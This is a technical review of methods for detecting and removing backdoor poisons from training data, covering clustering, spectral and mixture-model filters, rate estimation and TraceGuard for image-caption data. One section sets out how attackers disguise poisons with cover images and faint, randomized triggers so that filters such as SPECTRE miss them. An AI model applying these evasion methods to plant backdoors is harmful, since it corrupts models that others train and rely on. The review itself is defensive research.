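A defender who knows that a class is clean can leave it alone and doesn't need to assume a poison rate for it. Tests for contamination usually reduce each class's representations to one number and compare it with a threshold. The threshold is hard to choose because the number varies among clean classes, and a weak attack may change it by less than that. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) points out that detecting backdoored examples is ill-defined unless the defender assumes something about the data or the attack. The tests below assume that poisoned and clean examples have visibly different representations.

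### Splitting a class in two

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that a network assigns poisoned and clean examples to the target class for different reasons, so the activations in its last hidden layer should differ between them. Their method reduces these activations to ten dimensions and splits each class into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that minimises the squared distance between each example and the centre of its cluster. K-means returns two clusters whether or not the class contains poison, so the defender needs a rule for deciding whether it does. Chen and colleagues tried three rules on ten classes of handwritten digits, road signs and film reviews, each in a clean and a poisoned version.

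The simplest rule is based on the relative size of the clusters. If the defender expects at most 20% of a class to be poison, a cluster with less than 20% of the examples is suspicious. The defender has to assume a poison rate to use this rule, and it fails when the rate is high. Most of the clean classes split fairly evenly, but two split 30/70, almost the same as the 29/71 split in a class of warning signs with 30% poison.

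Another rule uses the silhouette score, which is high when examples lie much closer to their own cluster than to the other one. The clean classes scored 0.07 to 0.11 and the poisoned ones 0.09 to 0.33. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. Flagging every score above 0.10 would miss two of the ten poisoned classes and raise three false alarms, while flagging scores of 0.15 or more would miss three and raise none. The warning-sign class scored 0.09 both with and without poison, so no threshold could have separated the two versions.

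Exclusionary reclassification gave the clearest results. The defender removes one cluster, trains a new network on the remaining data, and uses it to classify the removed examples. The cluster's score is the number of examples that receive their original label divided by the number that receive the most common other label. The defender treats a cluster that scores below 1 as poison. Poisoned clusters scored at most 0.13, and clean ones at least 3.54. The method requires training a new network for each cluster tested. It also depends on the poisons being mislabeled, so it would probably miss those of a clean-label attack, which do show the target class.

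All ten poisoned classes had poison rates of roughly 10% to 30%, and k-means is less likely to find rarer poisons. Suppose the clean data are Gaussian with standard deviation σ in the direction where they vary most. Cutting the clean data in half across that direction reduces the total variance within clusters by 2σ²/π, or 0.64σ². Separating the poisons reduces it by p(1 − p)Δ², where p is the poison rate within the class and Δ is the distance between the clean and poisoned means. Separating the poisons is therefore the better split for k-means only if Δ exceeds about 2.2σ at a rate of 15%, 3.7σ at 4.8%, and 7.3σ at 1.2%. Reducing the data to ten dimensions changes these figures, but rarer poisons still have to lie farther from the clean data.

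Hayase and colleagues saw a similar decline. They gave the clustering defence the correct cluster and removed examples from it at random, 1.5 times as many as there were poisons. Against the clean-label attack, this removed 140 of 250 poisons, 17 of 125, and 5 of 62.

### Picking the most suspicious class

SPECTRE identifies the target class by comparing the classes' average quantum entropy scores. For whitened data with covariance Σ, this average equals Tr(QΣ)/Tr(Q), a weighted average of the variance in different directions. The average would be 1 if the filter whitened a class with its own covariance. SPECTRE instead whitens with the covariance of the examples left after a trial removal, so even a clean class scores somewhat above 1.

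SPECTRE's record of picking the right class in successful attacks is good evidence that the score can rank classes, since a random guess among ten classes would be right only a tenth of the time. But the algorithm always selects exactly one class, even when the attacker has poisoned none or two.

A minimum score would let SPECTRE report that no class is poisoned, but Hayase and colleagues do not propose one. Their plots suggest that it would have to be low. The target class scored roughly 100 with 500 clean-label poisons but only about 3 with 125 three-pixel poisons, and the three-pixel attack still worked 62% of the time. A threshold that catches that attack would have to be close to the scores of clean classes.

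### Comparing one group with two

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, developed a test called SCAn that can clear every class. It assumes that variation within a class, such as differences in pose or lighting, has the same distribution in all classes. The defender estimates the covariance S of this variation from a small set of trusted clean images, then fits each class in two ways, with one centre μ and with two centres μ₁ and μ₂. The test statistic compares the fits:

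J = Σ [(r − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ) − (r − μⱼ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μⱼ)],

where the sum runs over the representations r in the class and μⱼ is the centre of the group to which the algorithm assigns r.

Two centres usually fit better than one even in a clean class, so SCAn compares each class's J with those of the other classes. It subtracts the median J of all classes from the class's J, takes the absolute value, and divides by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme classes barely affect. The factor 1.4826 makes this measure match the standard deviation for Gaussian data. SCAn flags a class when the result exceeds e², or about 7.39.

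Tang and colleagues tested SCAn on a source-specific attack of their own, in which the trigger works only on images from one chosen class. The attacker also adds cover images, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. On GTSRB, a dataset of 43 kinds of traffic sign, they set the thresholds for SCAn and activation clustering so that each caught 95% of the target classes. SCAn then flagged 0.15% of the clean classes, and activation clustering flagged 77.5%. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 0% and 21.1%. At that setting, neither test flagged any clean classes under ordinary attacks.

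These conditions favoured the tests. A real defender can't set a threshold to catch 95% of the target classes without knowing which classes those are. There was also a lot of poison to detect. The 800 poisons on GTSRB made up 2% of the dataset, but a class there has about 930 images on average, so the poison rate in a target class of that size would be about 46%.

### Every class has its own baseline

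One threshold may not suit every class. Tran and colleagues report that the largest singular value was 1,194 for clean birds and 1,017 for clean cats, and that these rose to 1,613 and 1,884 with 500 poisons. A threshold of 1,400 would classify all four cases correctly, but a weaker attack could leave the value below it.

The two clean classes are the same size, so the birds' largest variance is (1,194/1,017)² = 1.38 times the cats'. If the poisons vary as much as the clean cats and lie along the cats' direction of greatest variance, they raise that variance by a factor of 1 + p(1 − p)(Δ/σ)². The poisoned cats look more suspicious than the clean birds only if p(1 − p)(Δ/σ)² exceeds 0.38. With 250 poisons, they must be about 2.9 standard deviations away from the clean cats, and with 62, about 5.6. Poisons in a direction where cats vary less must be even farther away to raise the largest singular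 value.

Trusted clean examples of the same class give the most direct baseline, but the defender has to compare equal numbers of trusted and untrusted examples. In 100 dimensions with a true variance of 1 in every direction, the largest variance along any direction in a clean sample is typically about 1.30 with 5,000 examples and 2.09 with 500. The largest variance in a full class would therefore look low next to that of a small trusted sample, and the test could miss real poison. The network may also represent images it trained on differently from new ones, so the trusted images should go through the same training as the others.

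SCAn needs less trusted data because it pools all classes to estimate one covariance. Tang and colleagues found that 0.3% of the dataset was enough against an attack on one class, and that the test still worked when up to 17% of the supposedly clean images were contaminated. Pooling depends on every class varying in the same way, which is more plausible for faces or traffic signs than for a mixture of animals and vehicles.

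Comparing classes with one another fails when an attacker poisons many of them. With 1% of GTSRB as trusted data, SCAn began to miss target classes once the attacker used eight triggers, each aimed at a different class. With 18%, it could handle 21 target classes out of 43. Once more than half the classes are poisoned, the median itself comes from a poisoned class. However, poisoning that many classes on ImageNet cut the attack success rate from 99.3% to 58.4% and the model's accuracy from 76.3% to 71.1%.

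The comparison also fails when there are very few classes. With two classes, the median lies halfway between their values of J, so both classes differ from it by the median absolute deviation. Each class scores 1/1.4826, or 0.67, however much poison one of them contains. Neither class in a spam filter's training data, "spam" or "not spam", could ever reach SCAn's threshold of 7.39. When Tang and colleagues tested a dataset of dogs and fish, they compared the raw values of J instead.

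A defender can use simulation to set a threshold without comparing classes. The defender generates many artificial clean classes with the right size and dimension, runs the whole test on each, and uses a high percentile of the results as the threshold. This accounts for sampling noise and for side effects such as SPECTRE's trial removal. But real representations often have heavier tails than a Gaussian, so a Gaussian simulation would set the threshold too low and cause false alarms. Fitting the simulation to the suspect class can set the threshold too high, because any poison in the class becomes part of the baseline.

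### Testing many classes at once

A test with a 5% false alarm rate has a 40% chance of flagging at least one of ten clean classes, if the results are independent. On 1,000 clean classes, it raises about 50 false alarms. If one class in 1,000 contains poison and the test has a 90% chance of catching it, a flagged class has less than a 2% chance of being the poisoned one.

The standard correction divides the error rate by the number of classes. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 1,000 classes below 5%, each test may have a false alarm rate of only 0.005%. For a Gaussian statistic, this raises the threshold from 1.6 to 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, so weak attacks become harder to detect. Calibration also becomes harder because, on average, only one in 20,000 simulated clean classes would exceed the new threshold, and estimating that threshold reliably takes many more than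 20,000 simulations.

Extrapolating from a Gaussian curve avoids the simulations but can be badly wrong. Tang and colleagues calculate that SCAn's threshold gives a false alarm rate below one in a billion, but in another group's later tests, SCAn removed examples from datasets that contained no poison. One likely reason is that ten classes give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the estimate is too small, an ordinary class looks extreme.

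A defender can also use two stages. A test at the 5% level reduces 1,000 classes to about 50, and the defender can then check those with exclusionary reclassification or have a person look at the images. The first test still misses some attacks, but its false alarms lead to extra checking instead of the loss of clean data.

### The lowest rate with a guarantee

Solving Tran and colleagues' separation condition, Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε, for the poison rate gives the smallest rate that their guarantee covers, with σ² again the bound on both groups' variance:

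ε ≥ 6σ²/Δ².

If the means are 10σ apart, the guarantee applies only when poisons make up at least 6% of the class, or about 320 poisons among 5,000 clean images. This figure assumes unlimited data. For finite samples, Tran and colleagues prove a version with a constant of 10 instead of 6, which raises the minimum to 10%. That version also requires a poison rate below 25% and a sample large enough for the number of dimensions, and it allows a 10% chance of failure.

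The table compares these minimum rates with the rate at which poisoned cats would look more suspicious than clean birds, if the poisons lie along the cats' direction of greatest variance.

| Distance between means | Guarantee with unlimited data | Guarantee with a finite sample | Cats exceed clean birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3σ | none | none | 4.4% |
| 5σ | 24% | none | 1.5% |
| 10σ | 6% | 10% | 0.4% |
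| 20σ | 1.5% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

The guarantee is much more demanding, partly because it concerns separating the poisons from the clean examples, which is harder than detecting that a class contains poisons. It must also hold for any distributions with the given variances, including very heavy-tailed ones.

Tran and colleagues' experiments fall well short of the condition for the filter's guarantee. Adding 500 poisons to 5,000 clean images moves the class mean by an eleventh of the distance between the two groups. The mean moved by 6.19 for birds and 7.34 for cats, so the groups were about 68 and 81 apart. The singular values imply that the clean standard deviation in the most variable direction was about 17 for birds and 14 for cats. The condition therefore requires poison rates of at least 37% and 19%, but the actual rate was 9.1%. The filter still worked, leaving at most 7 of the 500 poisons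 in every run with these pairs of classes. A possible poison rate below the minimum required for the guarantee does not show that a class is safe.

### False alarms on clean data

Two papers tested filters on datasets without any poison. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) used ResNet-20, a small network. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) used the much larger ResNet-18. The table shows the share of clean examples that each filter removed.

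| Filter | CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | GTSRB, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 spectral signatures | 15.0% | 15.0% | 39.1% |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 3.5% | 7.1% |
| SCAn | 0% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| SPECTRE | 1.5% | 7.5% | 3.1% |
| Confusion training | not tested | 2.2% | 3.3% |

The figures for spectral signatures and SPECTRE mostly reflect their settings. On CIFAR-10, the spectral filter's 15% matches an assumption of 500 poisons in every class. SPECTRE's 1.5% matches an assumption of 500 poisons in one class, and the 7.5% in the later paper would match 500 in each of five classes. Both filters always remove some data unless the defender assumes a poison rate of zero.

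Activation clustering and SCAn can judge a class clean, so their figures measure false alarms. But a low false-alarm rate is of little use if the test also misses attacks. With ResNet-20, activation clustering removed nothing from clean CIFAR-10, but it also removed none of the 150 poisons in two of the six standard attacks.

Confusion training, the method proposed in the later paper, trains the network on the suspect data together with trusted images that carry random wrong labels. The wrong labels stop the network from learning ordinary features but not from learning the trigger, so examples that it still classifies according to their labels are suspicious. The method raises more false alarms when it has fewer trusted images. It removed 2.2% of clean CIFAR-10 with 2,000 trusted images and 12.5% with 250.

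These false alarms lowered accuracy somewhat. A ResNet-18 trained on unfiltered data classified 94.1% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while networks retrained after the filters in the table had removed clean data scored between 91.3% and 92.8%. Confusion training scored 92.1% with 250 trusted images and 92.2% with 2,000, even though it discarded over five times as much data with the smaller set.

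Silhouette scores can also be high on clean data. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that clean sets and sets containing backdoored images had overlapping scores, and that many clean sets scored among the highest. The networks in that study had not learned a planted trigger, which may explain why the backdoored images did not stand out, but not why clean sets scored so high.

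### Classes that are naturally mixed

A clean class can contain distinct groups, such as deer photographed in snow. Tran and colleagues tested a mixed class by merging CIFAR-10's cats and dogs into one "pets" class and adding automobiles with a trigger. Their filter removed every poisoned image in all eight runs. When they instead labelled triggered pets as automobiles, it left at most six.

Chen and colleagues had similar success after merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoning it with 4s, 5s and 6s. Their clustering separated poisoned from clean images with 99.9% accuracy. They suggest that training didn't require the network to distinguish a 7 from an 8, since the two shared a label, but did require it to distinguish both from a 4. The poisons resembled the 4s, 5s and 6s the attacker had made them from, so they stood out more than the natural groups of 7s, 8s and 9s did.

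These experiments show that a filter can rank poisons above clean examples in a mixed class, but they provide less evidence about false alarms. Tran and colleagues report no run on the pets class without poison, so it is unclear whether that class would have looked contaminated when it was clean. Chen and colleagues tested their merged digits without poison. The silhouette score was 0.11, matching the highest among the other clean classes, and the clusters split 30/70, as unevenly as in any of those classes.

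Mixing data from different sources can cause many more false alarms. Li and colleagues ran TraceGuard, their filter for image-caption data, on collections without poison. It removed 5% to 10% of the examples when the data came from a single source, and 20% when they came from four sources in equal parts. In the mixture, it removed 41.4% of the examples from CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, but only 5.7% of those from the validation set of COCO, another captioned collection. It had removed just 5% of CC3M when it ran on that collection alone, without data from elsewhere to compare the examples with.

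TraceGuard also removes at least a minimum share of any dataset, so it can't classify a whole dataset as clean. A defender who combines several sources could test each one before merging them, which would prevent differences between sources from looking like poison. But each test would have a smaller sample, and the defender would have to correct for running more tests.

When a test flags a class, a person can often tell whether it is contaminated by comparing its two clusters. Chen and colleagues suggest viewing the average image of each cluster, or listing its main topics if the data are text. In their film-review example, the smaller cluster had 479 reviews, and its main topics included the trigger word.

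### Attacks that hide the separation

An attacker who knows about these tests can make poisons look more like clean examples. Qi and colleagues did this in their paper on latent separability by making three changes to an attack that blends a faint picture into each image. They added cover images with correct labels, as in Tang and colleagues' attack, so that the network could not rely on the trigger alone. They made the trigger fainter in the training data than in the test images. They also put a different random half of the trigger's pieces on each poison, which scattered the poisons' representations.

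Silhouette scores, calculated with the true poison labels, were 0.26 to 0.47 for six standard attacks, but 0.11 for the blended attack and 0.09 for a similar attack that used small patches. All four filters tested failed against both. SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poisons in the standard attacks, but only 6.9% of the blended poisons and none of the patched ones.

The cover images mattered most. The table shows SPECTRE's results against 150 blended poisons as the number of cover images increased.

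| Cover images | Attack success rate without a filter | Poisons removed by SPECTRE | Attack success rate after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 86.5% | 45.3% | 29.2% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| 200 | 74.1% | 0% | 78.2% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0% | 62.8% |

Hiding the attack weakens it, but 200 cover images were enough to evade SPECTRE completely while the trigger still worked about three quarters of the time. The results don't show whether SPECTRE chose the wrong class or chose the right one and ranked its examples badly. The cover images hid the attack only at moderate poison rates. With 1,000 poisons, the trigger became common enough that the network learned a strong signal for it, and the filters detected the attack much more easily.

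A poison rate calculated for the target class leaves out part of an attack that also uses cover images. An attacker with 150 poisons and 150 cover images controls 300 examples, but the cover images keep their correct labels and are spread across the classes. A test that compares classes therefore has no class entirely free of the attacker's images.

The defender's choice of network can make some disguised poisons detectable. SCAn was designed to detect Tang and colleagues' source-specific attack, but on CIFAR-10 it caught every poison with ResNet-20 and none with ResNet-18. Even with ResNet-18 alone, results can vary by dataset. In their confusion-training experiments, Qi and colleagues found that SPECTRE removed 90% of the blended poisons and 78% of the patched ones on CIFAR-10, but none of either on GTSRB. Confusion training removed at least 94% of the poisons in all three attacks on both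 datasets, but it needs trusted clean images. A clean result from one test on one network is therefore weak evidence that a class is safe.

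## Estimating how much to remove

After a test flags a class, the defender has to decide how many of its examples to discard. Several heuristics estimate this number from the data. At best, they measure only the poison that stands out from clean data, so the true rate may be higher.

| Method | What the defender supplies | Rule | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted sample | clean examples and a score threshold | subtract the share flagged in clean data | one rate | the threshold's recall is unknown |
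| Gaps and cut-offs | outlier scores | cut at a gap, a bend or a set distance | a removal count | clean scores also have gaps and long tails |
| Mixture model | scores and an assumed shape for each group | fit several groups and add up the suspicious ones | a rate and a list of examples | clean data can form several groups |
| Posterior distribution | several anomaly detectors and two prior probabilities | weight each group by its chance of being anomalous | a range of rates | the range depends on the priors |
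| Training loss | a grid of possible rates | stop when more trimming barely lowers the loss | one rate | a network can fit clean and poisoned data together |
| Learned split | control over training | separate examples by how a network learns them | two subsets | some poisons are no easier to learn |
| Test score | a published benchmark score | look for a score that is too good | a high or low rate | the test data may be clean |

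### Comparing a class with trusted data

Suppose a threshold on the outlier score flags 1% of a trusted clean sample and 5.5% of the suspect class. If the class has a poison rate of ε and the threshold catches a share r of the poisons, then

0.055 = 0.01(1 − ε) + rε, so ε = 0.045 / (r − 0.01).

If the threshold catches every poison, the poison rate is 4.5%, the lowest rate that fits. If it catches only 60% of the poisons, the rate is 7.6%. In a class of 5,250 examples, the defender would see 289 flagged examples either way, about 240 of them poisons. Discarding the flagged examples would remove all the poison in the first case but leave about 160 poisons in the second.

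A small trusted sample makes the estimate less certain. If five of its 500 examples (1%) score above the threshold, a 95% confidence interval for the share of all clean data that does so runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. With perfect recall, the estimated poison rate could then be anywhere from 3.3% to 5.2%. A defender who tries many thresholds and keeps the highest estimate will tend to overstate the rate.

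### Gaps and cut-offs in the scores

Without trusted data, a defender can sort the scores and cut at the largest gap, which may separate the poisons from everything else. But the highest scores in a clean class also tend to lie far apart, so this rule may remove only one or two examples. If the scores have an exponential tail, the average gap between the top two is 100 times the gap between the 100th and the 101st. A defender can also cut at an elbow, where the sorted curve flattens, or at a change point, where the scores on either side differ most. Clean scores have elbows and change points too, so these rules can produce a cut-off when there is nothing to remove.

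Some rules instead set the cut-off from the bulk of the scores and estimate the poison rate as the share of scores above it. In *Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Perini, Bürkner and Klami (2022) compared 21 threshold rules, including several based on outlier tests and the shape of the score distribution. One of the simplest rules flags every score that exceeds the third quartile by more than 1.5 times the distance between the first and third quartiles.

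The share of clean examples that the quartile rule flags depends heavily on the type of score. If clean scores are Gaussian, the rule flags about 0.35% of them, or 17 in a class of 5,000. Spectral signatures use squared projections, and if the projections are Gaussian, the rule flags 7.6%, or about 380. A defender could therefore estimate a substantial poison rate for a class that contains no poison.

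### Fitting groups to the scores

A mixture model treats the scores as coming from several groups, usually Gaussian, and estimates the size, mean and spread of each. If one group is poison, its share of the data is the poison rate.

Chan and Ong (2019), in *Poison as a Cure*, fit two Gaussians to the scores in each class. They score each example by taking the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the input pixels and projecting it onto the direction in which these gradients vary most within the class. The scores of clean examples cluster around zero, and those of poisons form a separate cluster.

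Like k-means, a two-group model returns two groups even for a clean class. Chan and Ong expect a clean class to split into similar groups of nearly equal size, which a defender could mistake for a poison rate of almost 50%. They therefore first measure how far apart the two groups' distributions are, using the Wasserstein distance. In all 18 of their CIFAR-10 experiments, the target class had the largest distance between its groups.

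The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is one way to choose the number of groups. It scores each model by how poorly it fits the data, plus a penalty for each parameter, and selects the model with the lowest score. In one dimension, another Gaussian group adds three parameters. With 5,250 examples, BIC includes the group only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than (3/2) log 5,250, or about 12.8. If the group consists of 250 poisons, each must add 0.05 to the log-likelihood on average. If it consists of 15, each must add 0.86, so BIC is more likely to miss rare poisons.

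BIC can also find too many groups. Real scores often have heavier tails than a Gaussian, and several Gaussians fit a heavy tail better than one. The improvement in fit grows in proportion to the number of examples, while the penalty grows only with the logarithm of that number. A large clean class can therefore be split into several groups, and the defender still has to decide which of them, if any, are poison.

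*A BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers* (2021) uses BIC first to choose the number of groups in each class, and then to decide which groups and examples to treat as poisoned. In the second step, it looks for choices that lower the BIC for the whole dataset. It adjusts one group at a time, so it may find only a local optimum.

### A range of rates instead of one

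Perini and colleagues developed a method that estimates a probability distribution over the rate. It has four steps:

1. Ten anomaly detectors score every example, which turns each example into a point with ten coordinates.
2. A Gaussian mixture model divides the points into groups, without a preset number of groups.
3. The method ranks the groups, putting those with high average scores and little spread first. It estimates the probability that the first group is anomalous, then the probability that the second is anomalous if the first is, and so on down the list.
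4. For each k, it calculates the probability that exactly the first k groups are anomalous. It uses these probabilities to average the possible total sizes of the anomalous groups.

The user supplies the probability that the data contain no anomalies and the probability that more than 15% of the data are anomalous. Both default to 1%. The method also excludes anomaly rates above about 25%.

On 22 datasets, including one pair about ice on wind turbine blades, the mean of the estimated distribution differed from the true rate by 2.6 percentage points on average, compared with 3.3 points for the best of the 21 threshold rules. The uncertainty estimates were also good, as the share of true rates that fell inside an interval was always within ten points of the stated probability.

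These were natural anomalies, not poisons designed to avoid detection. In a class of 5,000, an error of 2.6 percentage points is 130 examples, more than some successful backdoors need. The default priors also suit a dataset that almost certainly contains anomalies, whereas a defender checking 1,000 classes might expect 99% of them to be clean, not 1%. The 25% limit can also be too low, because poisoning 10% of a whole dataset can easily poison more than 25% of the target class.

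### Watching the training loss

*Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) introduced TRIM, a defence for linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. TRIM fits a model, keeps the points with the smallest errors, fits the model again and repeats. The defender has to supply an assumed rate ε, and TRIM keeps n/(1 + ε) of the n points, so ε is the ratio of poisoned to clean points, not the poisoned share of all points.

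*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) introduced iTrim, an extension of TRIM that also chooses the rate. iTrim runs TRIM at a series of evenly spaced rates and records the training loss at each. With all values scaled to between 0 and 1, it returns the first rate whose loss differs from the previous rate's by less than 0.001.

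They illustrate this with data on doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, to which they added 4% poison. The training loss was high at assumed rates of 0% and 2%, dropped almost to zero at 4% and then barely changed. The error on a separate test set was also lowest at 4%. But the rule, taken literally, returns 6%, because the first small change is between 4% and 6%. It can't return 0% even for clean data, because 0% has no lower rate to compare it with. In the main experiments the rates were 2.8 percentage points apart, so the lowest possible estimate was 2.8%.

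This slight overestimate did little harm. With 2% poison in the warfarin data, the median error across seven types of model rose from 8.49 to 11.07 without a defence, and iTrim brought it back to 8.51. Across 26 datasets, iTrim outperformed a version of TRIM that assumed a fixed rate of 14%, especially when the true rate was much lower. An ordinary validation set could not replace this rule, because any random part of a poisoned dataset probably contains poison too.

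The loss has a clear bend in these experiments because the poisons contradict the clean data, pairing ordinary inputs with extreme wrong answers. A backdoored network can fit both clean and poisoned examples, since the trigger distinguishes them. Its loss on the poisons may be as low as on clean data, and then removing them produces no bend. Müller and colleagues saw something similar with an older regression attack that placed poisons far from most clean points. Nonlinear models could fit both, and adding 10% poison raised a neural network's error only from 0.051 to 0.055.

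### Training a network to split the data

Networks often learn a trigger faster than they learn ordinary classes, so low loss can be a sign of poison. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, use this to train a network that specialises in recognising poisons. Their method, HARVEY, first trains a normal network and selects the half of the dataset with the lowest loss. It then trains a new network on this half and makes it unlearn the other half. HARVEY uses the new network to divide the data again and repeats the process, which strengthens the backdoor and weakens the network's ability to recognise the real classes.

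HARVEY scores each example with the loss C(1 − p), where C is a constant and p is the probability the network gives to the example's label. It treats the example as poison if the loss is below C/2, or equivalently if p is above one half, so the defender never sets a poison rate. By the last round, the network also fits many clean examples of the target class, so HARVEY uses the network from the first round to recover them.

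Zhao and Wressnegger report that HARVEY cut attack success rates below 2% even in the worst case. But most of their attacks poisoned 10% of the whole dataset (5,000 images on CIFAR-10), and the clean-label attacks poisoned at least half of the target class. With only 250 poisoned images, at least 99% of the first suspicious half would be clean, and the new network might learn the real classes instead of the backdoor.

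Xia, Hong and Wang (2024), in *CBPF*, begin with a smaller selection. They train a network for five passes through the data, then measure the difference between its two highest outputs for each image. On CIFAR-10, they treat the 3% of images with the largest differences as poison and the 1% with the smallest as clean. They add a harmless trigger to both sets, give each set its own new label and train another network on them. They then add the same trigger to the rest of the data, and this network sorts those examples into the two new classes.

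The average filtering success rate was 99.91% across six attacks on CIFAR-10, with 7% or 10% of the dataset poisoned. The number of examples finally removed adapts to the data, but the initial 3% is still an assumed rate. If CIFAR-10 contained 250 poisons, at least 1,250 of the first 1,500 suspects would be clean. ASSET, a 2023 method, also determines how many examples to remove as it separates the data by optimisation.

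Methods that look for fast learning fail if the network learns the poisons slowly. Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) found this in *FLARE* with two kinds of attack. An all-to-all attack teaches the network to assign triggered images to the class after their true one, and an untargeted attack gives poisons random wrong labels. In the first ten passes through CIFAR-10, the success rates of both attacks stayed below the network's accuracy on clean images, while those of ordinary attacks with one target class quickly approached 100%.

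FLARE uses abnormal activations from every hidden layer. It splits the whole dataset into two clusters and removes the more stable one, which holds together over a wider range of densities. The size of that cluster determines the fraction removed. As Hou and colleagues describe it, the rule always treats one cluster as poisoned, so it would remove data from a clean dataset too.

### Estimating the rate from a test score

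The unusually high test scores that Le and colleagues use to tell high poison rates from low ones can also give a numerical estimate, if the attacker has poisoned the test data. A backdoored model reproduces the attacker's summary exactly, so its BLEU score on a poisoned test example should be close to 100. If the normal score is s and a share q of the test set is poisoned, the average should be (1 − q)s + 100q. Therefore

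q = (observed score − s) / (100 − s).

The formula gives estimates of 0.6%, 4.9% and 9.8% when applied to their scores for the grammar-based trigger, where the true poison rates were 1%, 5% and 10%.

The lowest estimate is less useful than it looks. On clean test data, the poisoned models scored up to 0.6 points below the clean model, which is more than the half-point rise caused by 1% poison. The formula also estimates the test set's poison rate, which may differ from the training set's.

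### How TraceGuard chooses a removal fraction

TraceGuard, which Li and colleagues released in September 2026, looks for examples that are suspicious in several ways at once. It represents images and captions with a public CLIP model, so the defender doesn't have to train a network on the suspect data. It then calculates six features. Two measure whether examples with similar images have similar captions, and whether examples with similar captions have similar images. Two measure other mismatches between an example's image neighbours and its caption neighbours. The last two measure how often a phrase from the caption appears in the dataset, and how much better the caption would fit its image's neighbours without one of its phrases.

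TraceGuard combines these features into five rankings. An example's agreement count is the number of rankings that place it in the top 10%. The filter then chooses the ranking whose top examples also tend to rank highly in the others, and considers 11 cutoffs for it, from the top 1% to the top 70%.

For each share p, the contrast c is the average agreement count above the cut minus the average below it. TraceGuard considers only cuts with a contrast of at least 1 and chooses the p that maximises p(c − 2). If no cut qualifies, it sets p to 1%.

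The following invented example has 1,000 image-caption pairs, of which 50 have high agreement counts. Each ranking puts 100 pairs in its top 10%, so the counts add up to 500. The table omits cuts above 20%, which all score lower.

| Share above the cut, p | Average count above | Average count below | Contrast, c | p(c − 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.60 | 0.46 | 4.14 | 0.021 |
| 2% | 4.50 | 0.42 | 4.08 | 0.042 |
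| **5%** | **4.40** | **0.29** | **4.11** | **0.105** |
| 10% | 2.60 | 0.27 | 2.33 | 0.033 |
| 15% | 1.90 | 0.25 | 1.65 | −0.053 |
| 20% | 1.55 | 0.24 | 1.31 | −0.138 |

The rule selects 5%. The contrast alone is highest at 1%, but removing only 1% would leave 40 of the 50 unusual pairs in the data. Multiplying by p favours larger sets, while subtracting 2 penalises a set that grows by adding ordinary examples. The rule would select 10% only if the contrast there were above 3.05. The calculation would be the same if the 50 pairs were clean captions from an unusual website.

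The rule strongly favours small cuts. Unless many examples tie, the average count across the dataset is 0.5, and the contrast of any set larger than 10% is at most 0.5/p. At p = 30%, the limit is 1.67, so p(c − 2) is at most −0.1. A 1% cut with the minimum contrast would score higher, at −0.01.

TraceGuard then tries to improve the selected set. It looks for phrases that many of the suspicious examples share but that are rare in the full dataset, and forms a new set from every example containing them. If it finds no such phrases, it looks for a sharp drop in the feature values near the top of a ranking and takes the examples above the drop. It removes the alternative set with the highest contrast if that contrast is at least 1. Otherwise, it removes the original set.

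This refinement contributes much of the filter's accuracy. For an attack called MP-Nav, the original set contained 5% of the poisons and 20.1% of the clean examples, while the refined set contained all the poisons and 4.4% of the clean examples. Changing the removal fraction could not have done this, because moving the cutoff in the same ranking can either add examples to the set or drop them, but not both.

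### TraceGuard at different poison rates

Across 19 attack configurations, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean data. The best of three other filters removed 46.9% of the poisons and 23.0% of the clean data. After models were retrained on the data TraceGuard kept, the measure of attack success was 1% or lower in 13 of the 19 configurations.

Li and colleagues also compared TraceGuard with a rule that always removes 5% of the data. Across five attacks, the fixed rule left attack success rates between 59% and 100%, while TraceGuard reduced them to 3.2% or less. The removal fraction doesn't explain all of this difference, because TraceGuard also removed 5% in two of the attacks, MP-Nav and BadCLIP++. It must have done better there by choosing different examples.

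A more direct test of the removal fraction varied the poison rate of four attacks while keeping the size of each dataset fixed. When BadCLIP++ poisoned 20% of the data, TraceGuard removed 20.07%, including every poisoned example, and the attack's success rate fell from 99.2% to 4.0%. Removing a fixed 5% could have caught at most a quarter of the poisoned examples, even with a perfect ranking, and it left the success rate at 97.6%.

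At all four nonzero rates below 5%, TraceGuard removed 10% of the data but none of the BadCLIP++ poisons. This is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where it caught every BadCLIP++ poison even though the published recall, false positive rate and removal fraction imply that only about 0.3% of the dataset was poisoned. Li and colleagues resampled the data for the tests at different rates, which changed each example's neighbours and may have changed the rankings. Recall on this attack also varied from 1% to 100% when four other pretrained models supplied the representations.

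The filter can also remove far too much. When TokenSwap poisoned 25% of the dataset, the filter removed half of the dataset, including every poisoned example and a third of the clean ones.

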